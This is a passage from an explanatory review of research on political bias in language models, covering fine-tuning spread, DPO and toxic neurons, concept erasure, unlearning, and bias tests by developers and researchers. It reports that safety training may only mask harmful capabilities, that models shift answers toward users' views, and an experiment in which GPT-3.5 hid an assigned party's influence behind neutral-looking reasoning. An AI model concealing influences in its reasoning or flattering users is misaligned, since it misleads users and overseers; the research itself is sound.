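The spread suggests that a model's answers on different political topics depend on a shared component. Suppose the model's lean is *s* + *e* on economics and *s* + *c* on crime, where *s* is shared and *e* and *c* are specific to each topic. Training on economics changes *s* and *e* equally, because both affect the economics answers equally. If training raises the lean on economics by 2, *s* and *e* each rise by 1, so the lean on crime also rises by 1 even though no example mentioned crime. If researchers freeze *s*, *e* has to rise by 2 and the lean on crime doesn't change.

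Training GPT-4.1 on taxes moved its answers about criminal justice as far as its answers about economics. If the topics had nothing in common inside the model, the criminal justice answers would not have changed, so a shared component must account for nearly all of the shift. This fits the general left–right component that Hu and colleagues' probes seemed to detect alongside more specific ones. GPT-4.1 had already gone through alignment training, so that training can't have removed the component or made it unusable.

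A rival explanation is that 200 right-leaning answers teach the model to write as a conservative economist, and it then answers other questions as that person would. Graham and colleagues favour this as part of the explanation. They cite research on emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on insecure code becomes harmful in unrelated ways, and report that other researchers have traced this to internal features for personas. They haven't tested whether such features also explain political spread, and their own evidence comes from reading the answers. For example, the model trained on the classical music professor moved to the right on transgender people but to the left on the environment, which looks more like the views of a particular character than a uniform shift left or right.

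Their experiments with tone also support the persona explanation. When they rewrote the right-leaning economics answers in ChatGPT's usual style without changing the content, the share of extreme answers to the open questions fell from 28 to 2 percent. Tone therefore affects how far the views spread. Tone can't determine which way they lean, because the left- and right-leaning sets use the same academic prose and moved the model in opposite directions.

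Part of the spread may be shallower than either explanation implies. The right-trained models also became more likely to choose the right-hand turn at a fork in the road, and the left-trained models became more likely to choose the left. A political outlook wouldn't produce this, so some of the effect probably comes from associations between words.

The two main explanations are compatible. To imitate a conservative economist who also has conservative views on crime, a model needs information about which views usually go together, and a shared left–right component could store it. Training would then change which character the model imitates, and the stored information would determine that character's opinions. Both explanations may also apply to consistency training, which could have weakened a political lean in Qwen or trained it to imitate a more even-handed character.

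Researchers could test this on Qwen3-14B and Gemma 3 because their weights are public. Using only non-political questions, they could find a direction that separates the fine-tuned model's new voice from the ordinary assistant's, then remove that direction. If the political shift also disappeared, it probably came from the new persona. If the model sounded like the ordinary assistant again but kept its new politics, training had changed something more specific to political views.

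## Toxicity and gender bias: how hiding is told apart from removal

Long before they studied political neutrality, researchers asked whether training removes something from a network or only hides it. They asked this first about gender stereotypes in word embeddings and later about toxic language. In both cases, they developed tests that go further than those in most of the political studies.

### Gender in word embeddings

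A word embedding gives every word one fixed list of numbers, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Embeddings also absorb stereotypes from their training text. In 2016, Tolga Bolukbasi and colleagues showed that an embedding trained on news articles completed "man is to computer programmer as woman is to" with "homemaker". They measured a word's bias by its score along the direction from "she" to "he", and removed the bias by setting that score to zero for all words except those gendered by definition, such as "mother". In 2018, Jieyu Zhao and colleagues instead trained new embeddings that concentrated gender in the last number of each list, which users could drop.

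Both methods greatly reduced the bias by this measure. Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, tested whether gender could still be recovered in other ways, using the words that were most biased before debiasing. A clustering algorithm sorted 1,000 of these words into two groups by similarity alone, and a classifier trained on 1,000 words predicted the original bias of 4,000 others. Random guessing would be right half the time.

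| | Bolukbasi's method | Zhao's method |
|---|---|---|
| Clustering, ordinary embedding | 99.9% | 100% |
| Clustering, debiased embedding | 92.5% | 85.6% |
| Classifier, ordinary embedding | 98.25% | 98.65% |
| Classifier, debiased embedding | 88.88% | 96.53% |

The bias survived because the methods changed how words relate to "he" and "she" but mostly didn't change how those words relate to one another. "Nurse" was no longer closer to explicitly feminine words, but it was still close to "receptionist", "caregiver" and "teacher". With Bolukbasi's method, the correlation between a profession's original bias and the number of male-biased words near it fell only from 0.747 to 0.606.

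Gonen and Goldberg conclude that the methods mostly hide the bias. Their clustering result is particularly strong evidence because the algorithm separates two groups with a straight boundary. Even a linear probe could therefore have found gender in the debiased embeddings, though not along the one direction that the standard measure checks. But some of the remaining gender information is part of what the words mean. The most female-biased words included "breastfeeding" and "bra", and a good embedding should distinguish these from "burly". A recovery test can't separate a stereotype from knowledge about gender, just as a party probe can't separate a stance from political knowledge.

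### Toxic neurons in GPT-2

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, followed toxic language through direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method Meta also used for Llama 3.1. They studied GPT-2 medium, a small OpenAI model from before the chatbot era. Each neuron in an MLP has two fixed lists of weights, *k* and *v*. The MLP's output is

*m*₁*v*₁ + *m*₂*v*₂ + …, where *m* = *f*(*k* · *x*)

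Here *x* is the activation entering the MLP, and *f* leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged but maps large negative ones to nearly zero. So *k* determines when a neuron is active, and *v* is what the neuron then adds to the activation.

To find toxic neurons, Lee and colleagues trained a probe to separate toxic from ordinary online comments, which it did with 94 percent accuracy. They then selected the 128 neurons whose *v* was closest to the probe's direction. The words that the top vectors made more likely were mostly insults and obscenities. Subtracting one of these vectors from the last layer's activation lowered the average toxicity of the model's text from 0.453 to 0.305 on 1,199 provocative prompts, so the vectors influence the output.

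The researchers paired ordinary continuations of Wikipedia sentences with toxic ones and used DPO to train the model to prefer the ordinary ones. Toxicity fell to 0.208, but the weights barely changed. Every part of the network, including the toxic vectors, had a similarity above 0.99 with its earlier version.

Instead, the toxic neurons had become less active. Tiny changes in many earlier weights added up to a consistent shift in *x*, which moved *x* out of the region where these neurons respond. If *k* · *x* falls from 2 before training to −3 afterwards, the neuron's value *m* drops from about 1.95 to almost zero, even though its *k* and *v* are unchanged. Lee and colleagues conclude that DPO bypassed the capability without removing it.

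Tam makes a similar claim about Llama, that alignment training disconnected its partisan structure without deleting it, but Lee and colleagues have better evidence for theirs. They found the toxic vectors before training and tracked the same weights through it, while Tam found her party direction only in the finished model. Lee and colleagues' training was also much narrower than Meta's, targeting only one behaviour. It used DPO, which penalises departures from the original model, and they suspect this is why the changes were so small and widely spread.

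### Small changes across the whole network

In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?* (2024), Yang, Sondej and colleagues, including Lee, later found that this account was incomplete. (This is a different team from the one that compared steering methods.) They repeated the training on four models, then went back to each original model and set only its toxic neurons to their average values after DPO. If DPO worked by quieting these neurons, this change alone should have lowered toxicity almost as much as the training did.

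| Toxicity of the model's text | GPT-2 medium | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.545 | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.507 |
| After DPO | 0.210 | 0.241 | 0.245 | 0.191 |
| Original with 256 toxic neurons changed | 0.465 | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.455 |
| Original with about half of all neurons changed | 0.139 | 0.278 | 0.260 | 0.138 |

The 256 toxic neurons accounted for 24 percent of DPO's effect in GPT-2 and only 3 percent in Llama. The rest came from slight shifts in neurons throughout the network. After DPO, between 52 and 58 percent of neurons contributed less along the toxicity direction than before, and the others contributed more. Changing only the neurons that contributed less (last row of the table) reproduced most of DPO's effect in every model and exceeded it in two. The reproduced effect is this large partly because the test left out the changes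 that increase toxicity, but the result does confirm that DPO's effect is spread widely.

The finding contradicts Lee and colleagues' explanation of how DPO works, but it supports their claim that the toxic vectors remain, since those again hardly changed. Yang and colleagues infer that training only thinly masks harmful capabilities, so a small disruption anywhere in the network might bring them back. This is plausible given how widely the changes are spread, but their experiments measure only what lowers toxicity, not how easily it returns.

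The result is also a reason for caution about Tam's finding that five policy features were inactive in the instruct model. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model she also used, the neurons most obviously connected with toxicity accounted for very little of the effect of training. A few features with an obvious political meaning may likewise reveal little about how neutrality training works.

Yang and colleagues cite two further studies on how shallow safety training can be. Jain and colleagues, in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-Tuning?* (2024), found that the training makes superficial changes and leaves the undesirable capabilities in place. Qi and colleagues, in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), found that the training mainly changes the first few tokens of an answer. Neutrality training might work similarly, since Llama's balanced answer on abortion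 opened by calling the topic complex and sensitive, but neither study was about politics.

### Erasing a concept from activations

For linear probes, a concept counts as removed when no probe can predict it better than a constant guess, which gives every text the same score. Belrose and colleagues (2023) proved in *LEACE* that this happens if and only if the groups have the same average activation. The result holds for every convex penalty on wrong predictions, including those researchers normally use to train probes.

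One direction of the proof assumes that Republican and Democratic texts have the same average activation. A linear probe's average score for a group equals its score for the group's average activation, so any linear probe gives both parties the same average score. With a convex penalty, giving every text that average score leads to a total penalty no higher than that of scores that vary around it. Therefore, no linear probe can do better than one that ignores the activation.

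LEACE, short for "least-squares concept erasure", makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

new *h* = *h* − *S*⁻¹*PS*(*h* − average)

Here *S* rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, *P* picks out the part along the difference between the groups' averages, and *S*⁻¹ undoes the rescaling.

Four points from Belrose and colleagues show the effect. Here, the first number stands for a text's subject, 1 or −1, and the second for subject plus party, where party is 1 for Republicans and −1 for Democrats. As in the earlier example, a trained probe isolates party by subtracting the first number from the second. The third column shows the points after ablating that probe's direction, as Tam did with the party direction.

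| Text | Original | Probe's direction ablated | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republican, subject 1 | (1, 2) | (1.5, 1.5) | (1, 1) |
| Democratic, subject 1 | (1, 0) | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| Republican, subject −1 | (−1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Democratic, subject −1 | (−1, −2) | (−1.5, −1.5) | (−1, −1) |
| Republican average | (0, 1) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0, 0) |
| Democratic average | (0, −1) | (−0.5, −0.5) | (0, 0) |

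Ablation brings the averages closer but leaves them different, so a new linear probe could still beat guessing. LEACE makes the averages equal. In this example, it also makes the two texts on each subject identical, which removes all information about party but leaves the subject readable.

Belrose and colleagues tested LEACE on gender information in BERT, an older language model from Google, using a set of short biographies. After they applied LEACE to the model's activations, linear classifiers could predict a person's gender no better than chance, while the accuracy of a profession classifier fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 percent. The typical gap between men and women in how often the profession classifier was right fell from 0.198 to 0.084. But when they retrained that classifier on the altered activations, the gap rose again to 0.158.

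A later theorem may explain why so much of the gap came back. He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, point out that two groups can have the same average overall and still differ within each category, such as each profession. They proved that if an attribute is associated with the task, erasing it across the whole population must either destroy the linear signal for the task or leave the attribute linearly readable within the categories. In their tests on photographs of faces, attributes remained readable within categories after LEACE in all four image models.

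### What linear erasure leaves behind

Equal averages don't prevent a more flexible classifier from finding a concept. Suppose two Republican texts are at (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and two Democratic texts are at (1, −1) and (−1, 1). Both parties average (0, 0), so LEACE changes nothing. Yet a classifier that multiplies the two numbers gets 1 for each Republican text and −1 for each Democratic one. Even a straight line can put three of the four texts on the correct side, because LEACE's guarantee covers the penalties used to train classifiers, not their accuracy. *Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) gives a similar example with two groups of two points.

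Real networks can recover a concept after linear erasure. Belrose and colleagues had wondered whether a network trained under linear erasure would learn to encode the concept nonlinearly. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) reports such an experiment on an image model, where the concept was the picture's background. After LEACE at layer 9, a newly trained linear probe reached an AUC of only 0.59, but nonlinear probes stayed above 0.98. Within two layers, linear probes could detect the background again, because later layers can compute products of their inputs.

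Even if a linear probe fails at one layer, the model may still have the information and use it at a later layer. Belrose and colleagues partly address this by applying LEACE at every layer in turn, fitting each eraser to activations that the earlier erasers have already changed. The guarantee still covers only linear probes, and He and colleagues note that it holds exactly only for the data used to fit the eraser.

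*Nonlinear Concept Erasure* (2025) also targets nonlinear traces. Its method, LEOPARD, reduced the accuracy of gender probes on word embeddings to near chance in some settings. Gender became harder to recover as LEOPARD kept fewer dimensions, so thorough erasure can also discard other information. Belrose and colleagues conjecture that no practical method can block every nonlinear classifier without damaging the rest of the activation, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose.

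### Relearning as a test

Erasing a concept from activations also leaves the weights unchanged. When training does change the weights, a feature's absence from the output is poor evidence that it was removed. Samanta, Singh and Chaudhuri (2026) showed this in *Hidden, not Deleted* with a tiny network that compresses 16 features into four numbers and then reconstructs them. They trained it in two ways to stop reporting one feature, and the feature disappeared from the output both times. When only the output stage could change, the network had merely hidden the feature. Detection was near chance (AUC 0.505), but resetting a single number raised it to 0.815. When the earlier stage could also change, at the same rate, the network largely lost the feature. Detection stayed at chance after the same reset (0.501), and a linear probe's AUC fell from 0.867 to 0.511, though more flexible probes still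 found traces.

Large models can't be checked this directly, so researchers who study unlearning (the removal of particular knowledge from a trained model) often measure how quickly the knowledge returns with further training. If it is still in the weights, the model should relearn it faster than a model that never saw the material could learn it. *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning* (2026) made this comparison with Llama 2. After three common unlearning methods, the material returned rapidly. The paper's own method, DareU, resisted relearning better, but not as well as retraining the model without the material.

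Testing knowledge that the retraining didn't cover is also informative, because the model can't have learned those answers from the new examples. *Unlearning That Lasts* (2025) used its method, JensUn, to make a model unlearn five topics, then retrained the model on two of them. Accuracy on the other three was 5 percent after 200 steps of retraining and 15 percent after 1,000. In another test, retraining on up to 10 of 20 questions about one topic brought back at most one of the remaining answers. These are good results for JensUn, though it needed 400 steps of unlearning to be robust, twice the default. The 15 percent is evidence of surviving knowledge only if a model that had never learned the topics would score lower after the same retraining.

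Such durability seems unusual. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that existing methods tend either to leave the knowledge recoverable or to damage the model broadly. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) attributes this recoverability to the fact that most methods mainly alter the dominant components of a model's representations, which further training easily restores. It found that changes to minor components last longer.

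The choice of retraining text also matters, because even harmless text can revive knowledge that a model seemed to have lost. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) identifies syntax as the cause, so a political version of the test would have to vary the syntax of its retraining text as well as the content.

A test for a hidden political stance would also need a different comparison, because a stance has no correct answers to recover. Researchers could train one copy of a neutral model on left-leaning answers and another on equally strong right-leaning ones. If neutrality training had hidden a left-wing stance, the first copy should become one-sided sooner. Graham and colleagues' fine-tuning of GPT-4.1 comes close to this. On economics, it moved the model about equally far in either direction, which is no evidence of a hidden lean. But they measured how far the model moved, not how fast, and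 a model that already leaned left might have had less room to move that way.

### What erasing left and right might cost

Removing the distinction between left and right could make a model less neutral, since balanced answers depend on that distinction. After LEACE in the four-text example, a model could no longer identify which side an argument came from. Real models would probably lose less, since they can recover some of the distinction from other tokens or in later layers, but the erasure would then be less complete.

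Removing only one side might not be possible either. In some of Samanta and colleagues' networks, two features pointed in opposite directions along one axis. Erasing one with LEACE raised the error in reporting the other from 0.020 to 0.044, slightly worse than if the network had always reported that feature as absent. If a model represents left and right as opposite ends of one axis, erasing what it knows about one side would damage what it knows about the other. Separate axes for issues such as taxes and abortion would reduce the damage to other issues, but not to the opposing side of the same issue.

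He and colleagues' theorem suggests a related problem. Because the parties talk about different subjects, erasing party across all texts would either weaken the linear signal for subject or leave party readable among texts on the same subject.

No published experiment seems to have erased the left–right distinction from a language model and then checked whether the model can still present both sides. *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?* (2025) applies LEACE to politics and then studies refusals, but it fits the eraser on 150 politically sensitive prompts and 150 prompts about cultural taboos, which removes the difference between political and non-political requests rather than between left and right. *Hidden Persuaders* (2024), a study of models' political leanings and their influence on voters, lists as an open question whether developers can reduce a lean without harming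 a model's capabilities.

The closest evidence on how much erasing information harms a model comes from grammar. When Belrose and colleagues erased the distinction between nouns, verbs and other parts of speech at every layer of the original LLaMA 7B, the model's prediction error rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Erasing the same number of random dimensions made no difference, so the damage came from losing that particular information. Far fewer sentences depend on political party than on grammar, so erasing party should do much less harm to text in general, though it could still severely harm political answers.

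The same procedure would work for politics. Researchers could erase information about party at every layer of an instruct model, ask it to summarise both sides of many disputes, and have people from each side judge whether the summaries represent their arguments correctly. Erasing random dimensions would again be the control. If only the party erasure made the model mix up the two sides, neutral answers would depend on the same structure that must be absent for a model to pass a test of removal.

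## What tests of answers alone can and cannot detect

Checking whether training has removed something from a network usually requires access to its weights, and the companies behind the most widely used chat models keep theirs private. Outsiders can still ask these models questions and judge the answers, and the companies' published tests of political bias work the same way. These tests define a neutral answer differently, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

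### What each test counts as neutral

Suppose a user asks whether abortion should be legal, and the model sets out the arguments on both sides without giving a view of its own. The main kinds of test would treat this answer differently:

| Test | What the model has to do | Result for the balanced summary |
|---|---|---|
| Forced-choice questionnaire | Agree or disagree with a statement | Not allowed |
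| Parliamentary votes | Vote for or against a motion | Not allowed |
| Paired prompts | Carry out matching requests from opposite political sides | Even-handed if the matching request gets equally good treatment |
| Expert standards | Answer one prompt in a way that satisfies written rules | Neutral here, but a failure if the user had asked for one side's case |
| Simulated conversations | Answer a user who has revealed a political identity | A refusal, because the model took no position |

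### Questionnaires with no neutral option

Löhr, Yuan and Färber (2025), in *The Hidden Bias*, gave the statements of the Political Compass Test to eight models from the Gemini, GPT, Llama and DeepSeek families, which could only agree or disagree. People and language models had first classified the statements by political direction. If a model agrees with *A* statements of one direction and disagrees with *D*, its support for that direction is (*A* − *D*) / (*A* + *D*), and its lean is

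lean = (support for the right − support for the left) / 2

A model that agrees with nine of ten left-wing statements and three of ten right-wing ones scores 0.8 on support for the left and −0.4 on support for the right, so its lean is −0.6. A model that agrees with everything has a lean of 0, so a general habit of agreeing is not counted as a political position.

All eight models scored as economically left-wing and socially libertarian, with economic scores from −0.567 to −0.917. Llama 3.3 and two other models scored −0.917, which means they gave the left-wing answer about 96 percent of the time, averaged over the two kinds of statement.

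Researchers have long doubted how much such scores mean. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger et al., 2024) showed that models answer differently when they can write freely. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (Debevc, Chatterjee et al., 2026) measured how much the score depends on how researchers ask the questions, by testing eight Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 models under 300 combinations of language, instructions, answer format, option order and other conditions.

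Their analysis splits the variance of a model's score into two parts:

total variance = average variance within a wording + variance between the wordings' averages

Suppose a model scores −4 or −2 with equal probability under one wording, and 0 or 2 under another. The total variance is 5. Within each wording the variance is only 1, and the remaining 4 comes from the gap between the averages, −3 and 1. A researcher who tried only the first wording would call this model left-wing, and one who tried only the second would call it slightly right-wing.

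Averaged over all the combinations, most of the models still leaned toward the libertarian left. But instructions, language, answer format and letting a model write out its reasoning before it chose each changed the scores considerably. A single prompt therefore doesn't explain the lean, though its size in any one study may depend heavily on the prompt.

Scores near the centre are harder to interpret than scores far from it. Debevc and colleagues rotate the options so that a model that picks at random, or always picks the first option, averages zero. This prevents such habits from being mistaken for a lean, but they can still be mistaken for centrism. The questionnaire also weights its statements unevenly. Only 18 of the 62 affect the economic score, so each of them counts for more. If a model answered at random, its economic score would have a standard deviation of about 2 points on a scale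 from −10 to 10, so a single run that lands a point or two from the centre is weak evidence of either a lean or centrism.

### Votes on real motions

*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen, Burakowski and colleagues, January 2026) replaced the questionnaire's few dozen statements with motions that parliaments had voted on: 2,701 from the Netherlands, 10,584 from Norway and 2,480 from Spain. Each model had to vote for or against a motion after reading only the action it proposed, without the arguments for it. Most of the models had between seven and nine billion weights, and the two from OpenAI, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini, were already old.

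In all three countries, the models agreed most often with left-wing parties and least often with right-wing and far-right ones. Two models built for Norwegian and Spanish followed the same pattern. The researchers also learned how parties' votes relate to their ratings by political scientists, and used this to place the models on the same scales. In the Netherlands, the models landed among centre-left parties on economics. On social and cultural questions they scored around 5 or 6, close to the Christian Democrats, while the progressive parties scored 1 or 2. The study's conclusion that models hold liberal-progressive values therefore fits Norway better than the Netherlands.

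Agreement rates can also mislead if some parties vote yes more often than others. Suppose a left-wing party supports eight of ten motions and a right-wing party supports four. A model that votes yes on every motion, regardless of content, agrees with the left-wing party 80 percent of the time and with the right-wing party 40 percent. Comparing each model with one that always votes yes would show how much of the difference in its agreement rates this effect explains.

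A second experiment is less open to that problem. Chen and colleagues told the model which party had proposed a motion, tried every party in turn, and recorded how support changed:

change = 100 × average of (vote with the party named − vote with no party named)

where a vote for the motion counts as 1 and a vote against as 0. If a model supports 60 of 100 anonymous motions but only 45 when a party's name is attached, the change is −15. Support tended to fall most for right-wing parties, and GPT-4o mini showed this strongly in all three countries. The text of the motion stays the same and the model has to choose either way, so neither the motions' content nor the forced choice can explain why the drop differs between parties. But the model may have treated the name as a clue to what the motion was meant to achieve, which a human voter might do as well. Llama 2 7B responded differently and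 generally became more supportive when a party was named.

Rewording the voting instruction for the Dutch and Norwegian motions changed some of the smaller models' votes but not the overall pattern. The choice of questions seems to matter more. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) cites a study by Joel Barmettler in which most models leaned left on questionnaires but voted like moderates on 48 real Swiss referendums.

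### Whether a forced answer is a fair test

Tam argues that the left lean found by questionnaires may arise because they don't allow a balanced answer. A chat model that would normally describe both sides has to pick one, which it was trained to avoid, so its choice may be a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. The usual reply is that a model with no preference would not keep choosing the same side, so if it gives the left-wing answer 96 percent of the time, it isn't neutral, whatever it writes in longer answers.

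The reply is mostly sound, but it assumes that a model without a preference would split its answers evenly. Such a model could instead choose whichever answer sounds more familiar after a given statement, as a base model does when it continues a text. That habit would look like an opinion on a single statement, but over hundreds of statements, with some reversed so that agreeing means the opposite, it should consistently favour one side only if the familiar answers mostly come from that side. In that case the model has a default stance in the sense that matters for forced choices, even if nothing inside it resembles a conviction.

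The Spanish votes partly test Tam's objection, because Chen and colleagues let the models abstain, as Spanish lawmakers can. The models still agreed most with left-wing parties. But abstaining differs from explaining both sides, and a small model might rarely abstain.

So the two positions concern different situations. A forced choice is good evidence of what a model will do when a program or a user accepts only one word, but weak evidence of what it will write when asked to explain. Even a real lean in forced choices may have little effect on other tasks. When Debevc and colleagues gave models political roles and had them detect hate speech, the roles mattered less than the model's size and the group targeted.

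### How Anthropic and OpenAI test their models

Developers have an interest in the outcome of these disputes. Anthropic published its test in November 2025, when the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI" (Fortune, 2025). OpenAI had published one a month earlier. Both tests use open-ended requests, which allow a model to give a balanced answer.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) uses 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. Each pair approaches the same issue from opposite sides, for example by asking about Democratic and Republican health policy. The tasks include persuasive essays, stories, jokes and summaries of research. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether both answers were equally deep, engaged and well supported. On this measure Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97 percent, Grok 4 96 percent, Claude Opus 4.1 95 percent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94 percent,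 GPT-5 89 percent and Llama 4 66 percent.

Claude ran with the standing instructions from Anthropic's chat website, which tell it to be even-handed, while GPT-5 and Gemini had no such instructions. Those instructions may therefore account for part of the gap between Claude and GPT-5.

Using Claude to judge Anthropic's own products is a concern. When GPT-5 judged instead, it agreed with Claude on 92 percent of the pairs, more than the 85 percent agreement Anthropic found in a similar exercise with people. But two models that agree may still miss the same problems. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the judges differed most over Llama 4, and that GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer sounded helpful and neutral but didn't do what the user had asked.

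A model can also score high and still have covert political bias. The Qwen model that Phan and colleagues trained for consistency scored almost perfectly on Anthropic's test but showed clear asymmetries on their own test. Anthropic acknowledges that other measures might give quite different results.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) takes 100 topics and writes a question about each from five positions, from emotionally charged liberal to emotionally charged conservative. A model grades each answer from 0 (objective) to 1 for five faults:

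- dismissing the user's view
- amplifying the user's slant
- stating political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more fully than the other
- refusing without good reason

The worst older model scored 0.138, and GPT-5 showed about 30 percent less bias than its predecessors. Even the reference answers that OpenAI wrote as examples of objectivity did not score 0. Neutral and mildly slanted questions produced little bias, while charged ones produced more, and charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The models may move left more readily than right, or the liberal questions may have been more provocative, but the published scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

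OpenAI also estimates that less than 0.01 percent of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. The total includes answers about cooking and computer code. If one response in a hundred concerned politics, an overall rate of 0.01 percent would mean that one political answer in a hundred showed signs of bias.

### Judging one answer at a time

An evaluator can write down what a good answer to each kind of question looks like instead of comparing answers. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, did this for Forum AI, an organisation that builds such evaluations. They interviewed specialists in fields such as foreign policy, journalism and law, and turned the specialists' reasoning into a flowchart. An evaluator first decides what kind of prompt the user wrote, then applies the rules for that kind. If the user asks what the government should do,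 the answer should present the issue in a balanced way. If the user asks for an argument for one side, the model should provide it, and a refusal counts as a failure. If the question contains a false premise, the answer has to correct it without overcorrecting.

Two experts separately applied these rules to about 160 answers, and their agreement was 0.72, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. An automated judge then reproduced their verdicts fairly well, with an F1 score of 0.86 (F1 reflects both missed cases and false alarms, and 1 is the best score). The experts agreed less about which way the non-neutral answers leaned, at 0.65, just under the 0.67 that Goldfarb and colleagues require. People may find it easier to notice that an answer isn't neutral than to say whom it favours.

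Tests that grade each answer separately can miss covert bias. If a model writes a moving essay for gun control and a merely competent one against it, both may pass because each does what the user asked. Paired tests compare the two answers, but two equally bad answers can pass as even-handed, so an evaluator who cares about both bias and quality needs both kinds of test.

### Changing the user and pressing for an answer

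Anthropic's and OpenAI's tests vary the slant of the request but give the model no other information about the user. In ordinary use, people often reveal their politics before they ask a question. Timoneda simulated 7,500 such conversations in 2026 with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Grok 4.3, Gemma 4 31B, Mistral Small 3.2 and DeepSeek V4 Flash.

In the conversations about abortion, a scripted user chatted for seven turns and gradually revealed a position, which ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal across conversations. The user then asked "So should abortion be legal?" and pressed twice for a direct answer without hinting at a preferred one. In other conversations, the user asked the question without revealing anything first. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judged all the answers and gave those that took a position a score from 0 (illegal in all cases) to 10 (legal in all cases).

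| Model | Answers that took no position | Average score of the others, lowest to highest by user identity |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 7% | 4.82 to 8.40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 76% | 0.09 to 8.21 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 78% | 6.65 to 8.35 |
| Grok 4.3 | 85% | 0.07 to 4.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92% | Moderate on average |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% | None |

Timoneda counts any answer that takes no position as a refusal, even one that fully explains both sides. That is how Claude can have a refusal rate of 92 percent in Timoneda's test, while Anthropic reported rates of 3 and 5 percent for two earlier versions. Both Anthropic and OpenAI would consider many of the answers Timoneda counts as refusals to be good answers.

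All five models that ever took a position moved toward the user's side. For most of them, though, the averages come from a small minority of answers, and the users who got an answer may differ from those who didn't. Timoneda tested whether the results would hold if the missing answers had gone against the pattern as strongly as possible. On abortion, only GPT-5.5's result passed this very demanding test.

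Claude's main asymmetry was that it took a position in 35 percent of its answers to strongly conservative users and in about 3 percent of its answers to everyone else. Its positions with the conservative users were sometimes liberal and sometimes conservative, so it wasn't simply agreeing with them. The difference may exist because the script for the strongly conservative user makes more extreme claims than the script for the strongly liberal one. Claude's replies to the conservative user's last statement all argued for exceptions such as rape or ectopic pregnancy, which suggests that it was responding to an absolute position. Using scripts that independent readers had rated as equally extreme would test this explanation.

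Pressing a model for an answer can reveal positions that a single question misses. In February, Timoneda had run the same script on an older model, Grok 3. It took a position in at most 8 percent of its answers to the first question and the first press. After the second press, it took a position with 56 percent of strongly liberal users and 68 percent of moderately liberal ones, mostly in their favour, so a test that stopped one turn earlier would have missed most of these positions. By July, Grok 4.3 took positions with conservatives more often and no longer moved toward liberal users. If we score every answer without a position as 5, the two versions average 5.10 and 4.72, so the average alone would barely show the change.

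Every model moved toward the user's view on whether pineapple belongs on pizza, but all consistently condemned Nazism. Timoneda concludes that models can adapt to a user on any subject and that developers decide on which subjects they may do so. On climate change, four models gave almost the same answer to everyone, while Gemma often declined to answer sceptics. Grok 4.3 averaged 9.64 out of 10 for agreement with the scientific consensus when given no information about the user, and 6.78 with strong sceptics. Its average also dropped to 8.35 with users who strongly accepted the science, so adapting to the user can't fully explain the changes in its score.

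Adapting to each user is almost the opposite of hiding a stance, because a model that tells each user something different isn't keeping to a view of its own. The conversations in which the user revealed nothing are better evidence of default stances. In those, Claude, DeepSeek, Mistral and Gemma never took a position on the opening question about abortion, and Grok took one in about 2 percent of cases. GPT-5.5 nearly always took one, and its average score was 6.79, on the liberal side of the range from 4 to 6 that Timoneda set in advance as neutral. If that is a default stance, the model states it openly. The result fits poorly with OpenAI's finding of little bias on neutral questions, although OpenAI tested earlier models on many topics and Timoneda asked one very direct question.

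### Influences the model does not mention

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer, so a reader might look there for political motives. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested whether an influence on a model's decision appears in its reasoning. In the political part, they told GPT-3.5 Turbo, an old model, to answer the Political Compass as a Democrat or a Republican. In one version, they also told it never to mention the party and to make its reasoning look neutral.

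| Assigned identity | Change in agreement, no instruction to hide | Party mentioned | Change in agreement, told to hide | Party mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Democrat | +6.5 points | 67% | +14.5 points | 0% |
| Republican | +19.4 points | 18% | +23.4 points | 0% |

The percentages for mentions cover the cases in which the identity changed the model's answer. When told to hide the party, GPT-3.5 never mentioned it in its reasoning, yet the party still affected what the model agreed with, so someone who read only the reasoning would have missed the influence. This shows that a model can leave a political influence out of its reasoning, but not that GPT-3.5 had a party of its own to hide, because the experimenters assigned the identity and told the model to conceal it.

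The Republican identity changed agreement more than the Democratic one did, so Arcuschin and colleagues suggest that GPT-3.5 already stood closer to the Democrats. Agreement rates are a poor basis for this conclusion. If a model agrees with two left-wing statements and rejects two right-wing ones, then reverses all four answers when playing a Republican, its agreement rate is still 50 percent. In the experiment, both identities made the model agree more, although Democrats and Republicans reject different statements, so some of the rise may come from a greater willingness to agree when playing a role. The difference between the two identities was also not statistically significant. The formula that Löhr and colleagues use would show which way the answers moved, because it separates left-wing from right-wing statements.

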